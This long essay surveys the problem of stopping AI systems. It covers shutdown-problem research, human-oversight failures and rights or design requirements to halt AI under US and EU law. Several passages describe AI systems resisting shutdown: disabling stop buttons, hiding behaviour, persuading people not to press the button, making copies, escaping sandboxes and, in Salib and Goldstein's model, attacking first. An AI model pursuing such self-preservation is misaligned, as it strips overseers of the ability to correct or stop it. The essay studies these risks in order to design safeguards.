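A machine that learns by trial and error may also change its behaviour because people keep stopping it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important task of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns an average of only 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors, although its owner only wanted to keep it dry. A robot that could reach its own stop button might learn to disable it.

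They propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. They call a learning method safely interruptible if the machine, after many interruptions, ends up behaving as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property because it scores each step using the best action available next, even if the machine takes a different one, so a forced stop does not distort its estimates. Sarsa, another standard method, needs a small modification because it uses the action actually taken next, including a forced one.

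The proofs apply only if people do not interrupt the machine too reliably early on, because it has to explore enough to learn the task. They also depend on the designer specifying the task correctly, which is often the hardest part.

Orseau and Armstrong describe an agent that responds only to the interruption signals its designers chose, not one that anyone can interrupt at any time. If a law gave neighbours or bystanders a right to stop an agent, its maker would have to build in a signal for them.

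### Useful agents and the value of staying on

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether an agent can be useful and still have no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed, and proves three theorems about agents with consistent preferences. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press. An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but useful agents are rarely like that.

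An agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer could run for a short or a long time and discover zero to five facts in either case. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Under Thornley's conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of those pairs. In the other thirty or more, it has a reason to delay or hasten its shutdown.

Patience makes the problem worse. An agent that would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step would also give up 50 now to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101. Agents need this patience to be useful on long tasks, but it also makes them willing to use resources to control their shutdown buttons.

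A company could penalise an agent in training whenever it interferes with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would give much assurance. The agent might learn not to block the button physically but still hide its behaviour, talk people out of pressing the button, build a decoy or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Nobody yet understands these systems well enough to tell whether an agent has learned to avoid interference in general or only specific forms of it.

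Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that Thornley's agent chooses before anyone has asked it to stop. The request is itself evidence that continuing may be harmful. A dog that would rather eat something foul than leave it may still drop it on command, and an agent that cares about human wishes could likewise prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when asked. This is a good reply, but it relies on much the same reasoning as the Off-Switch Game and has the same weakness, because an agent that is very sure of itself or thinks the request is a mistake has little reason to change its mind.

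Thorstad also considers only existential catastrophe, where an urgent request ought to carry great weight. A request to cancel a small payment carries less weight, because less is at stake if the agent is wrong. Thorstad's argument may therefore weaken the case for expecting a disaster but do little to reassure someone with an ordinary complaint.

Another theorem, published by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar in 2023, implies that agents will often avoid shutdown in situations unlike any in their training. It assumes that training does not constrain what an agent does in such situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he accepts that current training may include few shutdown requests, and that adding more could make systems safer.

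One proposed solution, which builds on Thornley's work, is to train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested it on simple games in which an agent moves around a grid collecting coins. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. An ordinary agent usually extends the game and collects more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about length chooses at random whether to extend it, so it often misses the extra coins, and the loss grows with the number of extra coins available. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in the first place.

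A more direct approach is to make obedience absolute. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, require that an agent never block a shutdown its user wants or cause one its user does not want. According to Perez, they prove that no ordinary scale of rewards can express this rule, because the penalty for evading a stop would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing the task. The stop command must therefore rank above every other goal. Perez adds that this works only if the surrounding equipment can bring the system to a safe state.

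### An AI whose main goal is to be switched off

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The developer places the AI inside two nested sandboxes (closed computing environments). The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and anything that breaks out of it finds a simple shutdown button. An AI that is too weak to escape does its work, while one that has become dangerously capable escapes and switches itself off.

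It is hard to make every dangerous ability open the inner sandbox. Conitzer suggests detecting unrestricted internet access with a public website that shuts the AI down if it ever visits. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could detect skill at manipulation, since they should be easier to solve than manipulating anyone. These tests would miss abilities that the developer has not thought of.

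Conitzer shows that the method would prevent a dangerous AI under four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability there is a lower level at which an AI can already escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers finish testing an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
3. That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop creating stronger AI.

The last assumption may be the weakest. A company whose expensive system keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox until the system does its job, and Conitzer expects repeating this to end badly eventually. Another risk is that an AI works well for years, people come to depend on it, and it then finds a way out and shuts itself down.

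### What the law can require of the machine

In experiments, several leading models have resisted shutdown, sometimes despite instructions to allow it. Perez and Thorstad both caution that such tests are too limited to show how common resistance is. Perez concludes that the law cannot create a reliable stop inside an agent just by requiring one, and that regulators should instead require both limits on what the agent can do before any stop is necessary and controls that work without its cooperation.

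For a design requirement, this means specifying features an inspector can check, such as a spending limit or a way to revoke an agent's passwords. A rule that a model must not resist shutdown would be much harder to enforce, because a model could pass every test and still evade shutdown in a way nobody had tested.

A personal right to stop an agent needs such an external control even more. Widening the right gives the switch to people who know less about what the agent is doing, and in the Off-Switch Game an agent has more reason to bypass people who make more mistakes. In the bill example, if the people at the switch are wrong two times in five instead of one in five, the agent pays without asking once it is 75 percent confident, down from 89 percent. If a bank freezes the agent's access when the owner asks, the freeze works however reliable the agent estimates her judgement to be.

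Organisations must do some of the work because no product feature can. A company that retrains an agent on records of its past work should check whether the agent has learned to avoid situations in which staff used to stop it. A developer whose system sets off a safety mechanism needs a rule, written beforehand, about who may resume work and on what evidence. Without that rule, Conitzer's fourth assumption depends on people showing restraint while under pressure to continue.

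### Policies that rely on a person to intervene

Even a machine that obeys every stop command needs someone or something to give the command, and many laws assign this job to a human overseer. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten texts about American risk-prediction tools in criminal justice and child welfare.

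Twenty of the documents restricted decisions that software makes alone, as article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials may use their discretion to depart from the software's advice. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. None defined it precisely, but they suggested that the overseer should understand how the system works, weigh other evidence and have the authority to disagree.

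Green objects that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can oversee algorithms reliably, and that most of the research suggests they can't. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live face-recognition system judged them credible about three times as often as the matches were correct. American judges made the opposite mistake, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

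Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. But such cases are exceptions in Green's survey, and the policies also do harm when overseers fail, because a human check makes a doubtful system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the employee who approved its output.

Green studied people judging one prediction at a time, which is a somewhat different task from stopping a whole system. A caseworker may be unable to tell which of fifty risk scores is wrong but still notice that the software has flagged every family on one street. An employee who sees only one file at a time can't notice such a pattern. An organisation could fairly cheaply give somebody access to many cases together.

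### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less for oneself. It leads people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, or to follow its advice despite contrary evidence.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which Green cites, that people can miss events when an automated aid fails to alert them. Students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that told them when to respond, but it missed a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 percent of those events, compared with 97 percent for students without it.

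In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20 percent of the time and the most experienced about 46 percent.

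Neither experiment involved an agent carrying out a long task, where the overseer's job may be harder. Attention fades when a process rarely needs intervention, and a more reliable agent gives its overseer less reason to watch and less practice at intervening. Automation can also erode the skills a person needs to take over.

Software may detect some problems sooner. An agent often goes wrong through a series of small steps that each look sensible. Perez cites a 2026 study by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori in which a simple monitor detected 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. Such a warning gives an overseer something definite to act on. But a person who relies on the monitor may stop looking for the violations it misses, as the students did with their aid.

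### Pilots who continue the approach

Automation bias cannot explain every failure to intervene. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around, if the aircraft is not stable by a certain height, for example because its speed or rate of descent is outside set limits. Pilots have the training and authority to do this, and a clear trigger. Yet according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that studies aviation safety, they go around in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches.

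Almost all the flights that don't go around land safely, which probably explains much of why crews disregard the rule. Crews learn from each safe landing that the limits are stricter than they need to be, while a go-around uses extra fuel and time and carries some risk. Some of the decisions to land may have been right. But a rule that professionals disregard 97 percent of the time does not protect passengers on the few flights that are in real danger.

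An employee overseeing an AI system is in a similar position. Most alerts will turn out to be harmless, and colleagues see the downsides of a stop immediately but never see the harm it prevents. Better training alone is unlikely to change this. An organisation could set triggers that staff find credible and review decisions to continue as carefully as decisions to stop.

### Blame without control

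In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish and Tim Hwang had earlier called such an operator a "liability sponge".

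A bank employee might have to approve 400 automated decisions in a shift, at about one minute each, with no authority to suspend the software. The bank would formally have human oversight. If the software wrongly closed a customer's account, the records would show that the employee approved it. The bank would also have little reason to improve the arrangement, because it benefits from having an employee to blame.

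According to Perez, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers assume adding a person to an automated system combines the strengths of both, when it can combine their weaknesses. They conclude that the law should specify the person's role before requiring one. That role could be to correct errors, keep things working in an emergency, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or be accountable for the result, among other roles.

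These roles call for different people and different working conditions. Someone who hears a rejected borrower's appeal needs time and a willingness to listen, while someone who has to halt a runaway payment agent needs an unmistakable alert and permission to act without consulting a manager. A law that requires only "human oversight" allows a company to appoint one person who can do neither job.

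The distinction also affects what a personal right should contain. A right to human review protects dignity and sometimes corrects mistakes. But Green points out that the person has to ask for it after the harm has occurred, and the reviewer may not judge any better than the software. For someone who has lost access to her bank account, a right to have the closure suspended during the review would be more useful, because it would help her even if the reviewer was slow or trusted the software too much.

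Perez criticises the emphasis on overseers because it requires a human where the human is the part most likely to fail. A machine can stop itself before calling a person, and some aircraft already have software that overrides the pilots to keep the plane within safe limits. Similarly, a design requirement could make an AI agent's payments halt automatically at a set limit and let a person decide whether to restart them. An overseer who tends to accept whatever the system has done would then leave them halted, which is the safer mistake for most payments.

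Such a person still needs the authority to restart the system and enough information to decide. Green's proposal would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that its overseers can do what it expects of them, and to submit that evidence for public review and approval. Companies could run similar tests by planting known errors in an overseer's normal workload and counting how many she catches. After adoption, a duty to log every trigger and the overseer's response would give regulators an equivalent of the go-around figure, which exists only because airlines record what their aircraft do.

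## Proposals for a personal right to refuse or halt AI, 2018 to 2026

The people an AI system judges may have much better reasons to want it stopped than an overseer who works for the organisation using it. Since the GDPR took effect in 2018, scholars and governments have proposed giving those people a right of their own. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of a right to have a human review important automated decisions. The binding laws are narrower, and most let a person have a decision reviewed but do not halt anything in the meantime.

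### Why give the right to individuals

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human decision would have entitled Taylor to this attention, which she received by luck.

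Supporters also argue that software that sorts people without hearing them seems to treat them as objects, even if its decisions are right. Huq connects this argument with Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person merely as a means, and notes that Germany's constitutional court relied on human dignity when it struck down a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked aircraft.

A right to refuse or halt AI can also be based on personal autonomy. On this view, someone who does not want a machine to make decisions about her, or an AI agent to keep acting for her, can refuse or stop it without proving that it is malfunctioning. A worker who refuses a dangerous task, by contrast, must at least reasonably believe that the task is dangerous.

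A personal right also lets an individual act while a regulator is still deciding whether to open a case. If she can go to court, her right does not depend on whether the regulator has enough staff or any interest in her problem. Most of the American statutes do not let individuals sue, which makes them weaker than they look.

### What the proposals would let a person do

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. One of its principles was that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human alternative, but only "where appropriate", which depended on what people could reasonably expect in the context. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* also points out this limit. The Blueprint was not binding, so it created neither a claim nor a power in Hohfeld's terms.

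Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to the audits and impact assessments that dominated American proposals at the time. They build on due process, the legal tradition that a person should have notice of a serious decision and a chance to argue against it. They describe several versions of the right, which differ in how precisely the law specifies the steps and in whether it guarantees only a procedure or also sets criteria for who should win.

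One paper compares existing systems for contesting decisions, including two American ones that come close to a right to stop. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days of the bill can withhold the disputed amount. The card company must finish investigating within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Until then, it may not try to collect the money or report the cardholder as delinquent. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that hosts other people's material normally removes an item when a copyright owner sends a notice. The person who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the site then restores the item after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

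Both laws let one person's claim halt something before anyone has decided who is right, and both limit how long the dispute can last. This seems a better model for AI agents than a right to human review. If the household agent had paid the roofer by credit card, its owner could have withheld the money during the investigation, although the card company might have argued that she had authorised the agent to use the card. Under the copyright procedure, however, a false notice can keep lawful material offline for two weeks, and whoever posted the material can recover damages only if the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts.

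Kevin Frazier's *A Modern Consumer Bill of Rights in the Age of AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in 2025, proposed a "right to restrictions" on one's own AI agents. Consumers could set a firm budget for an agent and forbid it to make certain agreements without their explicit consent. They would decide in advance when the agent must stop, which matters because they may be asleep or on a flight when it goes wrong. If the agent had needed consent to pay anyone new, it would have had to ask before paying the roofer's first instalment.

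Frazier adds a right to leave, which would let people move or delete their data, and a right to a remedy, which would end forced arbitration (contract terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court).

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California has gone further than other American states towards letting people refuse an automated decision. Its privacy agency completed regulations in September 2025, and businesses already using such systems have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare. The opt-out has three steps:

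1. Before using the system on someone, the business tells her what it is for and how she can refuse.
2. She sends a request to opt out, and does not have to give a reason.
3. If the business has not yet used the system on her data, it must not start. If it has, it must stop as soon as feasible and within 15 business days, and pass the request on to the companies that process the data for it.

The exceptions remove much of this right to opt out. A business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Other exceptions cover hiring, admissions, and the allocation of work and pay, if the system works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The regulations also apply only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A bank can avoid them by having an employee who understands the software's output,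 considers it together with other information, and has the authority to decide differently.

In practice, the business often decides whether to offer a stop or a review. Most will presumably choose the review, because they can then run every application through the same software and pay for a human only when somebody complains. Even a successful opt-out leaves the system running on everyone else. A resident who gets no response cannot sue under these rules and has to complain to the agency or the state's attorney general.

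### Colorado's right to a human review

The Colorado General Assembly passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

It covers more software than California's regulations do. The software's output only has to be a more than trivial factor in the outcome, so a company cannot avoid the requirements by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendation. The company must give notice that it uses the software. If a decision goes against someone, the company must explain in plain language within 30 days what part the software played. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and request a "meaningful human review".

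Ben Green complained that policies requiring meaningful human involvement never defined it. Colorado defines it fairly well. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and training for the job, must look at the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer must also know the software's purpose, its limitations and the main factors that produced the result. A reviewer at Uber who merely confirmed the fraud software's findings would not meet this definition.

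The company owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens this protection. Rules that the state adopted on November 19, 2026 narrow the exception somewhat. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the relevant factors include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses must support its decision with specific evidence.

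An August draft of the rules came closer to requiring a halt. It called for companies to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected wrong data, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). The statute does not suspend the decision during a review, so a tenant could wait a month for the explanation, ask for a review and win it after the landlord has let the flat to someone else.

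Under the act, a person can correct a wrong income figure but cannot demand the correction of a score or prediction. The act also excludes fraud prevention from its definition of consequential decisions, so it may not help a customer whose bank account has been frozen by fraud-detection software. Without this exclusion, fraudsters would be quick to demand reviews, but it also leaves honest customers without that protection.

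Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. The office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The rights may take effect on January 1 before the attorney general can enforce them, because the AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

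A second Colorado law covers chatbots. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* summarises its duties, which include estimating users' ages, disclosing that the user is talking to an AI, protecting teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence, and having a procedure for users who mention suicide. An operator can do all this without halting the chatbot. Twelve states now have laws on companion chatbots, and none requires a halt. California's PAUSE Act would have required one, but it failed. Perez concludes that American state laws on AI impose duties to report, assess or disclose and give nobody the power to interrupt a running system. California's opt-out is a partial exception, because it lets a person end the system's use on herself.

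### Complaints, explanations and human contact in Europe

Articles 85 and 86 of the EU AI Act supplement article 22 of the GDPR, but neither gives a person the right to stop an AI system. Under article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The complainant does not have to be a victim or a customer, so the household owner's brother, who has no account with the agent company, could complain if he had evidence of a breach. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but it does not have to halt a system because one person asks.

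Article 86 entitles someone to a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about her that significantly harms her interests. It applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas article 22 often doesn't. She needs another law to get the decision changed. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for these systems until December 2027, so article 86 will probably have little effect before then.

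The planned Digital Fairness Act may add a right to human contact, which would let a consumer stuck with a company's chatbot insist on speaking to a person. Parliament and the member states would have to agree on a text after the Commission proposes one. The 2023 directive that created the withdrawal button already lets consumers who buy financial services online ask for a human before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards. Reaching a person does not itself stop the software, but it may be the quickest way for a customer with a runaway payment to get it stopped.

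| Right | Who can use it | What she can obtain | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's opt-out | A resident facing a significant automated decision | An end to the system's use on her, unless an exception applies | The system's use on everyone else |
| Colorado's human review | A person whom a covered decision has gone against | A new look at the decision, where commercially reasonable | The system, and usually the original decision until the review ends |
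| AI Act, article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | An authority's consideration of her complaint | Everything, unless the authority acts |
| AI Act, article 86 | A person whom a covered decision has harmed | An explanation | The system and the decision |
| EU right to human contact in online financial sales | A consumer | A conversation with a person | The system |

### A lawsuit to halt frontier development

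People who wanted a court to stop AI development have had to rely on much older laws. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal reported that they asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

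California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court can order a business to stop such practices. Plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, but they can sue even if they have no contract with the company and it holds none of their personal data. This makes the law attractive to people whom consumer and data-protection law doesn't cover.

The nonprofits first have to show that they are entitled to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and fear of a catastrophe does not meet that test. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a medical association to sue the insurer Aetna because it had spent staff time responding to the practice it was challenging. An organisation that has diverted staff to deal with the dangers of frontier AI could try a similar argument.

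They would then have to persuade a judge that developing these models is unfair. The leaders' warnings are unusually good evidence that the risk is real, since companies seldom say such things about their own products. But the warnings don't admit wrongdoing, and the companies can reply that they give them because they are trying to manage the risk. California courts also sometimes decline to use this law to settle complex questions of economic policy that they think belong to the legislature, and whether to halt a whole field of research looks very much like such a question.

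If the plaintiffs won, the order would have to define which models were too advanced, and someone would have to check what the companies were training. Models already in use could keep running, and developers outside the case could carry on. Plaintiffs seeking a preliminary injunction in California must also normally provide security for the losses a wrongful order would cause. For these five companies, that sum could be far more than a nonprofit could afford.

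A complete halt therefore seems unlikely. The suit could still matter if it survives the early motions, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents about the risks, and a legislature or regulator might act on what they found. Although the suit is private enforcement in form, the plaintiffs are asking a judge to exercise a public power to halt AI that no statute has clearly assigned to anyone.

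### Does the person want the system stopped?

Perez objects that a rejected loan applicant wants the decision reconsidered rather than the model stopped. If a court switched the model off, the applicant might wait longer while the bank found staff to read applications. The objection is convincing for one-off refusals.

It is less convincing when the harm continues. Someone whose disability benefit stops because of a software error needs the old payments to continue while officials argue about the new calculation. The owner of a misbehaving agent wants it stopped before anyone reviews its decisions. In these cases a temporary halt comes before the review, as with a disputed credit-card charge.

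The human may also well do worse than the machine. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after residents pressed for a return to human judgement. The city then found far fewer defective pipes. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist more on a human in the loop as the stakes rise, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as healthcare and transport. Appeals raise the same worry because, according to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes.

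Huq considers possible grounds for a general right to a human decision, including accuracy, the individual's participation and the quality of the reasons, and finds none of them sufficient. Huq argues that software does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose the goal and the training data. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The software should not rely on flawed data, should meet the industry's usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. It should not be used for moral judgements or where there is nothing measurable to predict.

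This answer works well for a city looking for lead pipes, but it would have helped Catherine Taylor less. A background check that is accurate overall can still flag the wrong woman, and she needed someone to notice a fact about her that the designers could not have foreseen. Huq's argument is also about decisions by the state, so it does not settle what a consumer may demand of a company, let alone whether she may switch off an agent that is supposed to be working for her. A consumer can choose to do her own shopping without anyone first showing that humans are better at it than software.

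### Harms that no single person can see

Suppose a lender's model rejects 30 percent of applicants from one district and 20 percent from another, although the two groups are equally likely to repay. Of every hundred applicants from the first district, ten have lost a loan because of the model's bias. None of the thirty rejected applicants can tell whether she is one of the ten, because each sees only her own rejection letter.

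Individual rights offer weak protection against this sort of harm. Huq thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance of power by each exercising a right. Huq points to half a century of American criminal procedure, in which the state often found other ways to get what it wanted. Frequent audits may be a more dependable check than individuals, who are too erratic.

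Kaminski and Urban can accept most of this, because they want a right to contest in addition to system-wide regulation. The two can also support each other. An auditor could use thirty complaints from one district to decide where to look, if somebody collects them in one place. Rejected applicants would learn more if they could resubmit an application with one detail changed, such as the address, and see whether the decision changed, which would make a personal right a crude test of the system. Colorado's act takes a small step in this direction by requiring companies to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to show compliance, though only the attorney general is likely to see them.

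### Stops that injure other people

When people can refuse or halt an AI system only for themselves, they seldom hurt anyone else by doing so. If one Californian opts out of automated tenant screening, the landlord has a little more work and the other applicants are hardly affected. But letting one person halt a shared system can harm its other users. If a patient could halt a hospital's scheduling software because it had lost her appointment, she would cancel everyone else's too. An AI agent company would soon go out of business if it had to shut down whenever a customer asked.

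The law can avoid this without abandoning the right. It could let each user freeze her own tasks at once, but require trained staff to check her report about the shared service and decide whether to stop it. California's refinery rule already divides authority in much this way. People would still need protection from other people's mistakes. Damages for knowingly false reports, like those the copyright law provides for knowingly false notices, would be a reasonable start. Honest but careless stops are harder to deal with. Making people pay for them would deter those who ought to stop a system, so letting the company restart quickly is probably better.

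### Too few requests, or too many

In a 2019 European Commission survey, fewer than one in ten Europeans said they had used their right to have a say in automated decisions, partly because of the effort involved. An AI researcher told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that contesting the use of personal data had been financially, emotionally and physically exhausting, even with a researcher's expertise and resources. The researcher wondered how a single mother or a teenager would manage.

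The technology trade association CCIA (2026) told Colorado's rule-makers that if every routine decision led to a notice and a right to human review, companies would put their effort into trivial cases and have less for people who had lost a job. It asked for a threshold that would exclude minor matters. The statute already excludes low-stakes and routine decisions, so the dispute is mostly about where to set the threshold.

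Both worries could turn out to be right. Once AI agents can write requests, a company may receive thousands about small price differences while the woman who lost her housing gives up on the second form. More notices and forms would not help her. Frazier similarly argues that consumers have no real liberty over their privacy if they must spend hours reading policies and adjusting each app. Frazier would let them choose their settings once for every app on a device. For the most serious decisions, the law could go further and make the protection automatic. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes a presumption in the August draft in favour of human review where a refusal would severely and irreversibly deprive someone of a basic need. A rule that also suspended the refusal until the review ended would protect people who had never heard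 of their rights.

### Giving rights to the AI system instead

All these proposals give rights to people, but Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving some rights to AI systems in order to protect humans. They consider future systems that are at least as capable as humans and whose goals conflict with their owners'. Under present law, such a system would be property. Its owner would want to switch it off or reprogram it as soon as a better-behaved replacement was available, and the system, expecting this, would have a reason to attack first.

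Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, which invented numbers can illustrate. If humans and the AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side therefore does better by attacking, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other side doesn't attack and 1 instead of 0 if it does, so both attack and end up with 1.

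If the AI can make enforceable contracts, and trade is worth another 2 to each side for as long as there is peace, then peace is worth 5 to each side, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. Neither side gains by attacking if it expects the other to stay peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better to fight, so the contracts make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

They would also let AI systems own property and sue for injuries, as corporations can. They doubt that a right against arbitrary shutdown would reduce conflict by itself. Humans would lose roughly as much from such a right as the AI would gain, so it would create no new wealth that both sides would lose by fighting. Humans also could not credibly promise to respect the right as AI systems grew more powerful.

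The argument could still limit the power to stop an AI. If an AI could sue, it might sue the owner who deleted it, and its business partners would want it kept running until it had performed its contracts. A legislature could respond by restricting only deletion and allowing reversible suspension, a distinction that Alexander and Simon draw. None of this affects the household agent, which has no rights and whose owner can cancel its tasks at any time.

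The strength of the proposal depends on whether humans would still have anything that such systems wanted to buy. Salib and Goldstein think humans would for longer than many people expect, because even a system that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to others. They concede that conflict could still break out, and consider imposing legal duties directly on the systems, which could include a duty to stop when a court orders it. They argue that further punishment would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off, but that one with property and contracts would have something to lose by disobeying.

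## The stop button as a design requirement, 2021 to 2026

Someone with a right to stop an AI system still needs a way to do it, and a design requirement makes the provider build one before the system reaches customers. The European Union put the best-known such requirement into its AI Act, then postponed it in July 2026, days before it was due to apply. California's legislature passed one for the largest models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. South Korea and Vietnam can require a company to stop an AI system, but neither clearly requires the company to have built a way to stop it.

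### From a button to a halt in a safe state

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the proposal that began the legislation, already required that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The proposal did not specify what condition the system should be in afterwards.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding a requirement that the system be able to halt in a safe state, with an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risks or harm the system's performance. The final text kept the safe-state requirement and dropped the exception. This was probably the right choice, because a provider convinced that its system was more reliable than its users could have used the exception to justify leaving out the button. The safe-state wording also already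 covers halts that are dangerous in themselves.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces the final wording. The provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
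4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This requirement is weaker than the phrase "stop button" suggests. A provider can argue that a button would be disproportionate for its product, or that the fifth item lets it offer a way to intervene instead of a way to interrupt. The provider may also choose, under article 14(3), between building an oversight measure into the system, where that is technically feasible, and specifying one for the deployer to carry out. A page of instructions on how to disconnect the software might therefore be enough. That would be adequate for a program that ranks exam scripts overnight, but not for an agent that sends messages all day.

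Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is stricter. It says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that systems should have mechanisms to help the overseer decide whether, when and how to intervene. The constraints matter most for AI agents, and a provider could implement them by putting the stop in the program around the model. But a recital only guides how an article is interpreted, so an authority could not fine a company merely for ignoring the recital.

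Two other provisions require documentation of oversight measures. Under Annex IV, the technical file that the provider prepares before selling the system must include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under article 14. Under article 13(3)(d), the instructions for use must describe those measures to the deployer. Perez notes that the only technical measures these provisions mention are those that help people interpret the system's output, so a provider could write at length about oversight while barely covering how to stop the system. A missing file can lead a national authority to restrict or recall the system. That is useful, but a missing file is easy to spot, whereas an inspector would have to test a stop button to find out that it works badly.

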